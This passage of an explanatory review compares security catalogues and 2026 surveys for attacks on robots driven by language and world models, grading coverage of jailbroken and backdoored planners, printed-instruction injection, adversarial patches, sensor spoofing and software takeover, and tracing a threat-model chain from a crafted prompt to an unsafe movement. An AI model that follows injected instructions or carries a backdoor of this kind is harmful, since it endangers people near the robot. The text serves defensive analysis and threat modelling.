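To protect the movement order itself, MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* recommends that devices authenticate the messages they receive and verify commands from remote systems before acting on them. MITRE also suggests filtering network traffic so that only approved commands get through, but warns that a badly designed filter could block valid ones. On a robot, blocking a valid stop command could be worse than letting through a false command to move.

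If all of these fail, mechanical protection still works. A bumper switch wired directly to the motor's power supply doesn't receive messages, so an intruder can't send it a false one.

### Bad orders from the right sender

The device catalogues mostly define a bad command by who sent it. The entry Unauthorized Command Message, for example, covers commands from someone who isn't allowed to give them. But when Robey and colleagues jailbroke the Go2 robot dog, the movement commands came from the dog's own planner through the normal channel, so authentication would not have blocked any of them.

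MITRE's method for detecting false command messages has the same limitation. It flags commands sent to physical equipment by any program other than the recognised control software. A jailbroken or backdoored planner is the recognised control software, so the method would not flag its commands.

Checking the content of a command works better than checking its origin. A controller that refuses any speed above walking pace will do so whether the command came from an intruder, a jailbroken planner or a planner that misread a sign. MITRE's advice to verify commands before acting on them could support such a check, but it is worded for remote systems, so an engineer might reasonably exempt a planner inside the same robot.

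### The 18 grades

These grades apply to the three catalogues combined. They are based on ESTM's technique descriptions, EMB3D's titles and the ATT&CK entries on messages, control, safety and damage.

| Attack | Way in | Manipulation of the model | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken planner | General: Input Injection (EST000097) | Absent | General: Loss of Safety (T0880) |
| Backdoored planner | General: Supply Chain Compromise (EST000004) | Absent | General: Loss of Safety |
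| Printed instruction | General: Non-Self Originated Sensor Signal (EST000030) | Absent | General: Impact (ETAC012) |
| Adversarial patch | General: Non-Self Originated Sensor Signal | Absent | Named: Damage to Property (T0879) |
| Sensor interference | Named: Non-Self Originated Sensor Signal | General: Data Manipulation (EST000193) | General: Impact |
| Software takeover | Named: Exploit via Radio Interfaces (EST000007) | Named: Unauthorized Command Message (EST000215) | Named: Loss of Control (T0827) |

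That makes five cells named, nine general and four absent.

Several grades here depend heavily on the entry on outside sensor signals. Most of its text is about signals that activate malware already on the machine, and its example of a camera detecting an anomaly fits that reading. A gyroscope can respond to sound without any malware, so the "named" grade for sensor interference depends on the few words about disturbing a chip's normal operation, together with the laser. The "general" grades for the note and the patch have even weaker support. A strict grader would mark both absent, because neither disturbs a chip.

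The backdoored planner's middle cell could be marked differently, since ESTM's entries on malware with a trigger describe a similar idea. It is marked absent because those entries are about code, and a tester who searched for malicious code would conclude that the planner was clean.

Injury gets only a general grade because the closest entry concerns failed safety systems. A robot can hit someone while every safety system works as designed, for example if its speed limit is too high. The advice attached to Loss of Safety does mention protecting people, and a more generous grader could raise two cells on that basis. The wrong basket or wrong aisle falls under ESTM's broad Impact tactic, which MITRE's *Tactics* defines to include interference with physical control processes. (The tactic is ETAC012 there but ETAC013 in Zuniga and colleagues' paper, so the name is safer than the number.)

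The gaps in the device catalogues are almost exactly the reverse of those in the catalogues that start from the model. The device catalogues explicitly list the one step absent from ATLAS, in which an intruder overrides the model. But they omit the four cells where an attacker manipulates the model itself, all of which ATLAS covers at least in general terms.

ATLAS's techniques for jailbreaks, backdoors, prompt injection and altered inputs count only as general, because they don't describe an attack on a physical system. Taking the better grade for each cell, from ATLAS or from the device catalogues, gives six named cells, 12 general and none absent. Five of the named cells come from the device catalogues, and the sixth, the way in for the adversarial patch, comes from ATLAS. The combined coverage is better but still has a gap, because ATLAS stops at the model's wrong output and the device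 catalogues start with an unauthorised message. An adversarial patch can make an arm swing into a shelf without any unauthorised message, and no entry in either set describes the controller accepting the model's mistake.

### Databases and scores for robot flaws

*Breaking the Laws of Robotics* (2017), a paper for the Black Hat security conference, proposed three requirements for an industrial robot well before language models gave robots orders. The robot must sense and act accurately, refuse instructions that would damage it, and never harm people. MITRE's device catalogues match the first two requirements better than the third, as the grades for property damage and injury show.

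The Robot Vulnerability Database, which the Spanish company Alias Robotics introduced in 2019, records bugs and weaknesses in particular robots and robot software, so that buyers can look up a model before they buy it. ESTM might describe the risks of radio connections in general, whereas a record in this database would identify the version with the flaw.

Researchers connected with the same company had proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System in 2018. Security teams usually rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10. CVSS's basic impact score covers the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but not whether the machine could injure someone. The robot version adds safety, among other factors.

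A simplified calculation shows the effect. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the impact of an ordinary flaw is:

impact = 6.42 × [ 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*) ]

Suppose a flaw lets anyone within wireless range change one setting on a cart. The flaw reveals no data and doesn't stop the cart, so *C* and *A* are 0, and CVSS gives a small loss of integrity the value 0.22. The impact is then 1.41. The flaw is easy to exploit, which adds 2.84, and the total rounds up to 4.3, a medium score.

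But the setting is the cart's top speed. Adding a fourth factor (1 − *S*) for safety, and giving *S* the value 0.56 that CVSS uses for a high loss, changes the impact to:

6.42 × [ 1 − (1 − 0.22)(1 − 0.56) ] = 4.22

The new total rounds up to 7.1, which is a high score under CVSS. The robot scoring system uses a different formula, with its own factors and weights, but the reason for the change is the same. A company that fixes high-scoring flaws first would now fix this one much sooner.

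The safety value depends on the machine, though. The same software flaw could be trivial on a robot vacuum cleaner and dangerous on a 300-kilogram cart, so a single published score can't be right for both.

Databases and scores of this kind also suit software flaws better than weaknesses in trained models. A Bluetooth flaw can be tied to a version number and may have a patch, but every version of a vision model is to some degree prone to misreading altered signs, so it is hard to say when a record of that weakness should be closed. Both projects also predate the language-model planners in the 18-cell test. An empty search result can mean either that the robot has no known flaws or that the database is no longer maintained, so anyone who searches it should check the date of the newest record for that manufacturer.

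### Standards and laws

Standards and laws state what a machine must withstand or what its maker must do. They mostly don't list attacks, so the maker has to identify the relevant threats.

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation in a workplace. The 2025 edition added coverage of cyberattacks that could affect safety. It also incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, including limits on how hard a robot may press against a person's body. The OWASP lists do not cover these force limits, which protect people regardless of why the robot moved.

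IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial automation. Its method is to divide a plant into zones, control the connections between them, and choose one of four security levels for each zone. The lowest level guards against casual or accidental misuse, and the highest against skilled intruders with large resources. Zones help against a software takeover because the intruder has to cross a boundary that someone can monitor. They don't help against an attacker who tapes a note to a wall for a robot to read, because that attacker crosses no boundary. IEC 62443 has no requirements written specifically for evasion, poisoning or prompt injection.

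The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires products with digital parts to be protected against unauthorised access and against tampering with data, commands and programs. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that from December 2027 makers of connected products sold in the EU, including robots, must supply free security updates, generally for at least five years. The update requirement could be the most valuable of these rules for a robot like the Unitree Go1, whose undocumented remote connection stayed in place after sale.

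The Act comes closer than the standards to naming attacks on models. Under its introductory text, makers of products that count as high-risk AI should consider "data poisoning or adversarial attacks" when they assess risk. "Adversarial attacks" would cover evasion, but the text doesn't name prompt injection. The introduction to an EU law helps to interpret the law's requirements but isn't itself a requirement.

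The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Its section on protection against corruption requires that connecting another device to a machine not create a hazard. Makers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must keep evidence of any intervention in that software. A separate provision requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The regulation doesn't name evasion, poisoning or prompt injection, but an altered planner file would plausibly count as corrupted software. The provision on malicious attempts is a better fit for a sticker on a sign, since the sticker corrupts nothing inside the machine.

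The regulation also has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which broadly means behaviour that changes through learning. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. These limits would help against all six test attacks if they didn't depend on the planner. It is less clear which robots the rules cover, because many run a model that finished learning before it left the factory. A maker could argue that such a model no longer evolves, even though its behaviour came from training and an attacker can fool it in the same way as one that is still learning.

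## Taxonomies written for embodied AI

ATLAS and MITRE's device catalogues each describe only part of a typical attack on a robot. Several research teams have tried to classify attacks on the whole robot instead, and four of them published surveys between February and August 2026. The August survey describes 14 of the 18 test cells on a physical system, more than any of the catalogues above. But it is a research paper that nobody has promised to maintain, and it reports tests on a real robot for just over a quarter of the attacks it records.

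The earlier *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a much simpler division, sorting vulnerabilities by origin. Exogenous vulnerabilities, such as physical attacks, come from outside the robot, and endogenous ones, such as software flaws, come from within. Many attacks need both. In the UniPwn takeover, an intruder standing nearby with a radio exploited a flaw in Unitree's software.

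### Whether robots fail in a new way

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that researchers have split the subject in two. Some study language models and their jailbreaks, while others study cyber-physical systems (machines under computer control) and look for false sensor readings, unstable control loops, forged motor commands and bad timing. According to Ma and colleagues, neither approach explains a large class of failures in which each part works as intended but the robot still causes harm.

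They start from the gap between a sensible plan and a safe one. A planner that learned from text knows that people push and lift things, but the text rarely mentions friction or the direction of a force. The outcome of an action also depends on the situation, which control engineers write as:

*sₜ₊₁* = *f*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)

Here *sₜ* is the state of the robot and its surroundings, *aₜ* is the action, and *sₜ₊₁* is the state that follows. The word "push" names the action but not the state. Small errors can grow as they pass from perception to planning to movement, and a series of individually safe actions can lead to a dangerous state.

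Ma and colleagues add that the parts of a robot are optimized for different aims. The planner is optimized for plausible goals, the path software for efficient routes, and the controller for accurate movement. Each passes on a simplified result. The planner may have information that a glass is fragile, but the controller receives only a path, which doesn't indicate why it should slow down.

One of their examples, an instruction to push an object to the edge of a table, is a good test of the argument. Suppose the object is a heavy pan and a toddler is on the floor below. A filter for harmful requests would pass the instruction because it describes an ordinary chore, and authentication would pass the motor commands because they come from the robot's own planner. Even with accurate sensors and an arm moving slowly within its limits, the pan would still fall on the child.

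The usual defences from both fields miss this accident, so the example supports Ma and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the cause is fundamentally new. Ordinary safety engineering, in the form of a laser scanner that stops the arm whenever a person comes close, would have prevented the accident. So would improving the model so that its planner interpreted the room more accurately. The scanner would work poorly in a kitchen because it would stop the robot for much of the day. Ma and colleagues similarly note that industrial safety standards assume a structured workcell and only partly address changing surroundings.

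Control engineers also knew long before language models that an action's outcome depends on the system's state and that feedback can amplify errors. The newer problem is that a planner trained largely on text now chooses the robot's actions in rooms nobody has prepared for a robot.

The pan accident has no attacker, but someone could cause it deliberately by choosing when to give the instruction or by moving the pan. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes HazardArena, a benchmark that isolates this kind of danger. It uses pairs of scenes with the same objects, layout and required action, where only the context determines whether the action is safe. An entry on jailbreaks wouldn't lead a tester to try such an attack, because the instruction's wording is innocent. OWASP's excessive agency entry comes closer because it covers damaging actions from any cause.

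### Five layers in the May survey

Li and colleagues published the broadest of the four surveys in May. It covers more than 500 papers, partly because they included research on ordinary vision and language models when that research seemed relevant to robots. They divide a robot into five layers, each adding an ability and the risks that come with it.

| Layer | What it adds | Example | Main attacks |
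|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensing the surroundings | Face-recognition door control | Altered inputs, backdoors, sensor spoofing and jamming |
| Cognition | Understanding scenes and instructions | Museum guide robot | Jailbreaks, false predictions, hijacked reasoning |
| Planning | Choosing steps and routes | Autonomous vehicle | Altered inputs, jailbreaks, backdoors, dishonest robots in a team |
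| Action and interaction | Moving and handling things near people | Robot arm or humanoid | Altered inputs, backdoors, bad behaviour spreading between robots |
| Agentic system | Memory, tools and self-improvement | Future robot with long-term memory | Tool misuse, memory poisoning or leakage, cascading failures |

The layers help a buyer work out which risks apply. A robot with no long-term memory, for example, isn't exposed to memory poisoning. But the scheme assumes that each layer contains the ones before it, which isn't true of every machine. A factory arm that repeats a fixed movement can crush a hand even though it does hardly any planning.

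The boundary between cognition and planning is also hard to apply. BadNAVer and PINA are both attacks that use malicious language against navigation robots, but Li and colleagues put BadNAVer under cognition and PINA under planning. Their summary table lists jailbreaks only under planning, so readers who rely on it would miss the ones in the chapter on cognition.

### Twelve attack surfaces in the August survey

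The August survey, by Liu and colleagues, sorts attacks by where the attacker first gets in. They define an attack surface as the earliest boundary at which an attacker can directly make some of the system's information untrustworthy.

| Code | Attack surface | What the attacker controls first | Attack records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS01 | Model, data and supply chain | Training data, a model or a component, before use | 16 |
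| AS02 | User instruction | The text or speech that sets the robot's task | 15 |
| AS03 | Context and memory | Examples, history or retrieved documents | 2 |
| AS04 | Physical semantic environment | Signs, screens or labels that the robot reads correctly | 10 |
| AS05 | Perception and sensors | The raw image, sound or other signal | 29 |
| AS06 | World state and localisation | The robot's record of where it and other things are | 4 |
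| AS07 | Reasoning and internal representations | The model's intermediate steps | 12 |
| AS08 | Task planning and goals | The goal, the plan or the route | 17 |
| AS09 | Action, code and tool interfaces | The code or commands that turn a plan into action | 29 |
| AS10 | Middleware, network and external services | Robot software, network links or cloud services | 6 |
| AS11 | Communication between robots | Messages or memory that robots share | 4 |
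| AS12 | Execution control and availability | Motor commands, trajectories or stopping | 5 |

The numbers add up to far more than the survey's 58 records because one attack can have several codes.

Liu and colleagues write an attack as ⟨*B₀*, *M*, *P*, *E*⟩, where *B₀* is the first boundary the attacker crosses, *M* is the method, *P* is the path through the rest of the system, and *E* is the final effect. For a kitchen robot with a backdoored planner, *B₀* is AS01, *M* is the backdoor, *P* runs through the plan and the commands, and *E* is the cut hand. Separating *B₀* from *M* is useful because a method such as prompt injection can enter through a user, a document, a sign or another robot.

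A coder finds *B₀* by working through twelve yes-or-no questions in order and stopping at the first "yes". The first question is whether the attacker corrupted the training or the supply of the model. If so, the coder records AS01, even if a visible object later triggers the backdoor. Some attacks fit more than one category. For example, an intruder who gets in through a robot's network software and then drives the motors fits both AS10 and AS12, and the coder records AS10 because its question comes first.

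The 58 records go up to 15 August 2026. Fifty are about a large general-purpose model that helps control a robot, three are about closely related systems, and five are about supporting infrastructure such as ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. Liu and colleagues recorded the method, the attacker's access and the test setting, among other details. They admit that assigning several of the codes involves judgement, but they don't report in their methods section how often two coders agreed.

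The published table also has no column for the primary surface. This matters most for AS04 and AS05. The rules put a sign that the camera reads correctly under AS04 and a pattern that corrupts the image under AS05, but eight of the ten AS04 records are also coded AS05. The AS05 count of 29 therefore includes attacks in which the camera worked correctly.

Liu and colleagues coded 61 defences in the same way. Forty-six cover AS09, where a program can check a command just before the robot acts, and only two cover AS10. A check at AS09 can stop an obviously dangerous movement, but it may approve an unsafe one if an attacker has already falsified the robot's record of where people are.

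### One printed note under both schemes

In Samarakoon and colleagues' experiment, a printed note made models plan to put plastic fruit in the wrong basket. Under the August rules the primary code is AS04, because the text was really there and the models read it correctly. The August table also lists AS05 and AS08 for this study.

The fruit note is harder to place in the May scheme, where it could reasonably go in either the cognition or the perception layer. The most similar attack there is probably CHAI, which uses deceptive signs and which Li and colleagues classify as a jailbreak under cognition. But they define a jailbreak as a way around safety constraints, and no safety rule forbids putting a plastic banana in a red basket. They classify another attack that uses printed text under perception, because the words override what the vision model recognises.

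| Attack | May survey | August survey |
|---|---|---|
| Printed note | Cognition, as a jailbreak, or perception | AS04, with AS05 and AS08 |
| Backdoored planner | Planning, as a backdoor | AS01 |

The two classifications point to different remedies. An engineer who files the note under cognition would probably try to make the model better at recognising malicious instructions. Under AS04, the question is whether a sign should be able to change the robot's task at all. Liu and colleagues point out that even a harmless sentence can lack the authority to change the task, so a filter for malicious text wouldn't solve the problem. For the backdoor, the May scheme focuses on the planner and the August scheme on the planner's supplier.

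The August scheme is better for prevention because it identifies where to block an attack. It is harder to use after an accident because investigators see the wrong movement first and may never learn whether it began with a sticker, a poisoned model or a false message.

### Attacks on a robot's predictions

Some robots predict the results of an action before they carry it out. A world model is the part that represents the current surroundings and predicts how they would change under possible actions:

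*x̂ₜ₊₁:ₜ₊H* = *W*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*:ₜ₊H₋₁)

*W* is the world model, *sₜ* is the current state, and the result is a predicted future for the next *H* steps of a proposed series of actions. A warehouse cart could predict what would happen if it turned, waited or drove on, then choose the action whose predicted future scores best.

*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) surveys attacks on embodied AI systems that use world models. It follows a world model through seven stages, from collecting training data to long-term use with memory and tools. At each stage, it examines which of seven properties an attack damages. These include an accurate picture of the present and predictions that obey physics.

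An attacker can falsify the predicted future directly. PhysCond-WMA alters the maps or object outlines that guide a prediction, so the predicted scene still looks believable but has errors in details that matter for planning. The August scheme has no surface specifically for prediction, and its table lists this attack under three codes (AS05, AS06 and AS07).

An attacker may also need to change only the ranking of the predicted futures. In an invented example, a cart gives waiting for a pedestrian a score of 8.2 and driving on a score of 8.5, and chooses the lower score. Reducing the second score by 0.4 makes the cart drive on. A test of average prediction accuracy could easily miss this change of less than 5%. The example shows why Liu, Chen and colleagues treat the ranking as a separate target.

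Some newer models produce a predicted video of the future together with the robot's action. In an attack called BadWAM, the video can look normal while the action is wrong, so a person who checked only the video would approve the action. A poisoned world model can also spread its faults to other robots if a company uses it to generate their training examples.

The most worrying case is a world model used as a safety checker. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a mobile robot near a glass door with an adversarial sticker beside it. The robot proposes a path, and the checker approves it after predicting that the path will be clear for three seconds, but the path runs into the door. An attacker could also make the checker wrong about how objects move, which rules apply or how certain its prediction is. Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend measuring how often the checker predicts that an action will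 be safe and it turns out to be unsafe.

The door scenario is hypothetical. Much of the survey's evidence comes from related systems, such as video generators and programs that predict traffic. Liu, Chen and colleagues write that direct evidence of attacks on the ranking is only beginning to appear.

### The 18 grades

The grades for the August taxonomy use its definitions and its discussion of each surface.

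| Attack | Way in | Manipulation of the model | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken planner | Named: user instruction (AS02) | Named: task planning (AS08) | General: physical safety |
| Backdoored planner | Named: supply chain (AS01) | Named: supply chain | General: physical safety |
| Printed instruction | Named: physical semantic environment (AS04) | Named: physical semantic environment | General: physical safety |
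| Adversarial patch | Named: perception and sensors (AS05) | Named: perception and sensors | Named: execution and availability (AS12) |
| Sensor interference | Named: perception and sensors | Named: world state (AS06) | General: physical safety |
| Software takeover | Named: middleware and network (AS10) | Named: execution and availability | Named: execution and availability |

That makes 14 cells named, four general and none absent.

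The high score is partly circular, because Liu and colleagues built their taxonomy from the same research that supplied the six test attacks. Their 58 records include RoboPAIR, CHAI and the printed-note study. A taxonomy should be able to classify the studies it was built from, so the score is weak evidence of how well it would handle an unpublished attack.

The way in for software takeover could count as general, because AS10 covers robot networks and stolen credentials but not Bluetooth. The patch's physical result counts as named because AS12 describes frozen robots, although AS12 could never be a patch's primary surface under the coding rules.

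The last column is weaker than the rest because Liu and colleagues deliberately record an attack's effect separately, so that every attack ending in a wrong movement doesn't receive the same code. But they list no effects, only broad objectives such as integrity and physical safety. A strict grader could mark the four general cells as absent. A short list of results, such as a collision, a dropped object or excessive force, would fill the gap without changing the twelve surfaces.

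### Tests in simulation and on real robots

The August table gives a test setting for each attack, and a count of those labels produces this split.

| Test setting | Attack records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot, with or without simulation | 16 | 28% |
| Other physical tests, usually with simulation | 9 | 16% |
| Simulation only | 24 | 41% |
| Described as physically realisable or transferable, with no physical test listed | 3 | 5% |
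| Software, system or offline tests | 6 | 10% |

Some of the labels are wrong, or at least overstate how realistic the test was. The printed-note study is labelled "real robot", although no robot moved. The label for CHAI mentions only physical scenes, although the CHAI team attacked a real robotic vehicle. Liu and colleagues list POEX, a jailbreak for robot planners, as simulation only, but Li and colleagues report that its developers tested it on real robots. Another jailbreak study is labelled "simulation / mobile robot", but Li and colleagues report that it was set in EyeSim VR, a simulator.

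Correcting these labels would change the totals by only one or two. Either way, researchers have used physical equipment to test a substantial minority of the attacks, and simulation alone is the most common setting. The share tested on physical equipment also varies by attack surface. Seven of the 16 supply-chain records have the label "real robot", but three of the four records on communication between robots are based on simulation alone, so the fleet attacks that would worry a warehouse owner have some of the least physical evidence.

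Liu and colleagues propose two success rates that show why the setting matters. For *N* test tasks:

planning success = (plans that meet the attacker's goal) / *N*

execution success = (final physical states that meet the attacker's goal) / *N*

Suppose an attack corrupts 80 of 100 plans, but the robot reaches the attacker's goal only 20 times because in the other 60 cases it can't grip the object or its collision software intervenes. The attack's success rate is 80% at planning and 20% at execution, so only a quarter of the corrupted plans lead to the intended harm. A paper that reported only the planning rate would greatly exaggerate the danger.

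A simulator can measure execution success too, but it tends to idealise vision, movement, communication delays and safety stops, so it can overstate or understate an attack's effect. Glare may spoil an adversarial patch that worked in simulation, while a delayed stop command may make a real attack worse. Liu and colleagues suggest starting in a simulator, then testing with real sensors, and finally attacking a complete robot at low speed and force, with soft targets and a separate emergency stop.

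### Snapshots without shared names

The August survey's cut-off came a few weeks before RoboCurve published its RoboHarm results, so the survey doesn't include them. It also omits older work such as MuTRAP, the 2025 backdoor attack on kitchen robots, although the May survey covers Robo-Troj, which, like MuTRAP, plants a backdoor through a soft prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a static survey can't keep up and call for an open database that other researchers can correct.

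Research groups have an incentive to publish a new taxonomy rather than maintain someone else's. The four surveys of 2026 appeared within seven months, and each has its own categories. AS04 is a convenient code for a printed instruction, but the May survey doesn't define it, and a robot maker that used it in a test report would have to explain it.

Attack names don't solve this problem, because surveys can use the same name for different attacks. In the August survey, TRAP is an adversarial patch that hijacks a VLA's reasoning, while in the May and July surveys it is an attack on the ranking of predicted futures. Two engineers who agreed to test a robot against TRAP could therefore run different experiments.

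The surveys also reflect the preferences of the researchers whose work they collect. Li and colleagues list 11 white-box attacks on VLAs, and eight of them used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. A shared benchmark makes results easier to compare, but it also makes some attacks much easier to study than others. Anyone with the right computer can alter LIBERO's camera images thousands of times, while testing whether false memories still mislead a delivery robot after a month of work requires running a robot for a month. The August survey has only two records on context and memory.

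## Studies that compare or combine the catalogues

An engineer can use several catalogues together. In 2026, one research team looked up each possible attack on a robot in whichever of three catalogues described it. The team found entries for most of what an attacker does, but none for the robot's movement. Three other teams measured how many known threats the catalogues contain. All three reported gaps, but their results depend heavily on which threats they chose and how they counted a match.

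### A threat model of one robot

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyses a ground robot that takes its orders from a language model. The robot sends its sensor readings to a nearby server, which passes the user's instruction and a description of the scene to the language model in the cloud. The model returns a plan, and the server turns it into commands and sends them to the robot over a wireless link.

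The researchers drew this system as a data-flow diagram, in which shapes represent programs, stored data and outside parties, and arrows represent the data flowing between them. Five programs run on the server: the user interface, one that builds the prompt, one that exchanges messages with the cloud model, one that turns camera images into descriptions, and the orchestrator, which converts plans into commands.

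A trust boundary is a line on the diagram where assumptions about safety change. Nagaraja and colleagues drew one around the server and another around the robot. The cloud model is outside both, so they treated every plan it returns as possibly unsafe. Data crosses or bypasses these boundaries at six points.

| Crossing | Between | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| i | User and server | Instructions and status reports |
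| ii | Server and cloud model | Prompts and plans |
| iii | Fixed camera and server | Video of the workspace |
| iv | Outside data services and the server or cloud model | Maps, weather and other information |
| v | Server and robot | Commands and sensor readings |
| vi | Robot and surroundings | Movements, and whatever the sensors detect |

At each crossing, they looked for threats with STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of its six threat types. For this robot, spoofing could mean posing as the operator, and tampering could mean changing a movement command on its way to the wheels. Repudiation means that someone can deny an action because no reliable record of it exists. Eavesdropping on the prompts is information disclosure, jamming the wireless link is denial of service, and using a firmware flaw to gain full control is elevation of privilege.

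All six kinds of threat can apply to a program, but only three apply to a data flow, which can be altered, read or blocked. The analyst works through a fixed set of questions for each data flow and the programs at its ends, which makes the search for threats systematic.

The researchers named ordinary intrusions using ATT&CK, attacks on learned models using ATLAS, and attacks through language using OWASP's 2025 list. They don't give a total, but their appendix lists 38 threats at three of the six crossings: 12 at the user interface, 10 at the link to the cloud model and 16 at the link to the robot. They label 26 of these as conventional cyber threats, 10 as conversational and two as mixtures. Only one is labelled "adversarial", and it is also labelled "conventional". However, the table leaves out the crossings for the fixed camera and the robot's surroundings, where most attacks on perception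 would start.

STRIDE has no category for injury, so Nagaraja and colleagues treated safety as a security objective alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. This led them to extend their analysis beyond the server to the robot's actions.

### From an instruction to a movement

The researchers traced three attacks from the entry point to an unsafe movement. The shortest starts when a malicious operator, or someone using an operator's account, types a crafted instruction.

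| Step | Crossing | Entry the researchers cite |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker submits the instruction | i | Prompt Injection (OWASP LLM01) and LLM Jailbreak (ATLAS AML.T0054) |
| The server adds the scene description and safety rules, and sends everything to the cloud model | ii | None |
| The model returns an unsafe plan, such as driving at an obstacle | ii | The same prompt injection, now taking effect |
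| The orchestrator turns the plan into commands without checking that they are safe | v | Improper Output Handling (OWASP LLM05) |
| The robot carries out the commands | vi | None |

The second step needs no entry because the server is operating normally. None of the three catalogues has an entry in this analysis for the last step, which is the one that hurts someone. ATT&CK has no entry for any step in this chain, although it would have one if the attacker had first stolen the operator's password.

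Part of this gap comes from the choice of catalogues. The researchers used the Enterprise part of ATT&CK and not the industrial part, which has entries for loss of control and damage to property. They also mention External Harms as a representative ATLAS technique but don't use it in any of the three chains. With either the industrial part or External Harms, they could have labelled the collision, but not the step before it, in which a robot accepts a harmful order from its own legitimate server.

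The attack works only if the instruction reaches the model, the model produces an unsafe plan, and nothing later in the system catches it. Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that this design relies entirely on the model's training, which the attacker's instruction is written to defeat. An independent check on the commands would stop the attack.

The second chain is the printed-instruction attack, with a fixed camera instead of the robot's own. Image software converts the attacker's sign into a text description, which the model then reads. In the third chain, the cloud model queries an outside data service during planning and receives a false notice that the site has suspended obstacle avoidance in that zone. The server has no record of this exchange, so its owner would not find the notice in the logs after a crash. Like the first chain, both end in a movement that has no identifier.

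The analysis covers five of the six test attacks. It omits the backdoored planner because the researchers assumed the model was bought from a supplier, and they excluded poisoned training and attacks on that supplier. They did not build a robot or run attacks, and relied on published experiments such as RoboPAIR.

The entries they chose for sensor interference show how much judgement a match can involve. They file a false GPS signal under ATT&CK's data manipulation, sound aimed at a motion sensor under a sub-technique of ATLAS's Craft Adversarial Data, and a blinded camera under ATT&CK's denial of service. The 18-cell test used ATLAS's Physical Environment Access for a similar false reading. Each choice is defensible, but engineers who chose differently would produce reports that are hard to compare.

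The same identifier can also refer to different risks in different editions. OWASP has since reassigned LLM05 to Data and Model Poisoning, so a reader who looked up the fourth step of the chain in the 2026 list would find the wrong risk.

### Three attempts to measure gaps

Nagaraja and colleagues used the catalogues but didn't score them. Three other studies came closer to scoring them, though none was about robots. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) matched a short list of attacks to the NIST taxonomy and ATLAS. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) searched incident records and research papers for threats missing from ATLAS. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against a long list of threats to groups of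 cooperating AI agents.

| Study | Threats | Who chose them | Who judged the matches | Versions compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | 11 attack types | The researchers, from earlier guides and papers | The same researchers | NIST's 2025 edition, and an ATLAS release with older entry names |
| Foundjem and colleagues | 93, including 26 from ATLAS itself | The researchers, with keyword searches and software agents running on GPT-4o | The researchers and their agents | An ATLAS copy with 52 techniques |
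| Nguyen and colleagues | 193 | A generative AI model, with a first review by one certified professional | The researchers | NIST's 2025 edition, and no stated ATLAS release in the method section |

### Eleven attacks matched to NIST and ATLAS

Kiribuchi and colleagues at the Japan AI Safety Institute wrote for security staff who are new to AI. They wanted a simpler scheme than NIST's, which gives model poisoning three identifiers depending on the type of system and the attacker's goal. Their scheme sorts attacks by technical method alone.

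They found no match in the NIST taxonomy for two of their 11 types, code injection and adversarial fine-tuning. They found no match in ATLAS for prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning or Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. ATLAS also had no match for two subtypes of attack on training data: attribute inference, which works out a private detail about a person in the data, and property inference, which works out something about the dataset as a whole.

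The scores from those results depend on how the attacks are counted. Of the 11 main types, the NIST taxonomy covers nine (82%) and ATLAS covers eight (73%). But the researchers divide attacks on training data into six subtypes. If each subtype counts separately, there are 16 attacks, of which NIST covers 14 (88%) and ATLAS covers 11 (69%). The gap between the two catalogues then grows from nine percentage points to 19.

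The list of attacks is also somewhat biased towards NIST's catalogue. Kiribuchi and colleagues write that the sources cited in NIST's report played a substantial part in their analysis, so NIST's catalogue is likely to contain most of the attacks they list.

Some of the matches are also arguable. The table pairs Rowhammer with NIST's entry on model extraction, but that match only fits attackers who use memory errors to steal a model, not those who use them to damage it. The table also lists adversarial fine-tuning as missing from NIST, although NIST's glossary includes fine-tuning circumvention, which seems to be much the same thing. Whether it is missing therefore depends on whether glossary entries count as coverage.

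The larger problem for a robot's owner is that the study records a match only as yes or no. Both catalogues get a "yes" for evasion, whether or not an entry mentions road signs or a moving camera. Like CVSS, the study also sorts consequences by confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it has no category for injury.

### Threats missing from ATLAS

Foundjem and colleagues used five AI agents to refine search terms, read papers, extract attack methods and link them to known software flaws. They did not study attacks on such agents, although the title of their paper suggests they did. They also examined public machine-learning projects and report a total of 854, but the counts they give for their two sources, 845 and 11, add up to 856.

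Of the 93 threats, 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from the literature. Only the 67 threats from the other two sources can show gaps in ATLAS, because the first 26 are already in it.

The method is better suited to studying common threats than to finding overlooked ones. The researchers randomly sampled 300 of the 4,820 articles their literature search returned, so a threat described in only one of the 4,820 had about a 6% chance of being in the sample. The search terms also included the names of familiar attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion and backdoors, and a paper on an entirely new threat might not use any of them.

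The incident search used terms such as "attack", so it would probably have missed a collision that nobody had yet recognised as deliberate. It also returned at least one case that has little to do with attacking AI, the theft of $50 million from a cryptocurrency fund called The DAO. The table of affected models lists "N/A" for that theft, and ATLAS doesn't need an entry for it.

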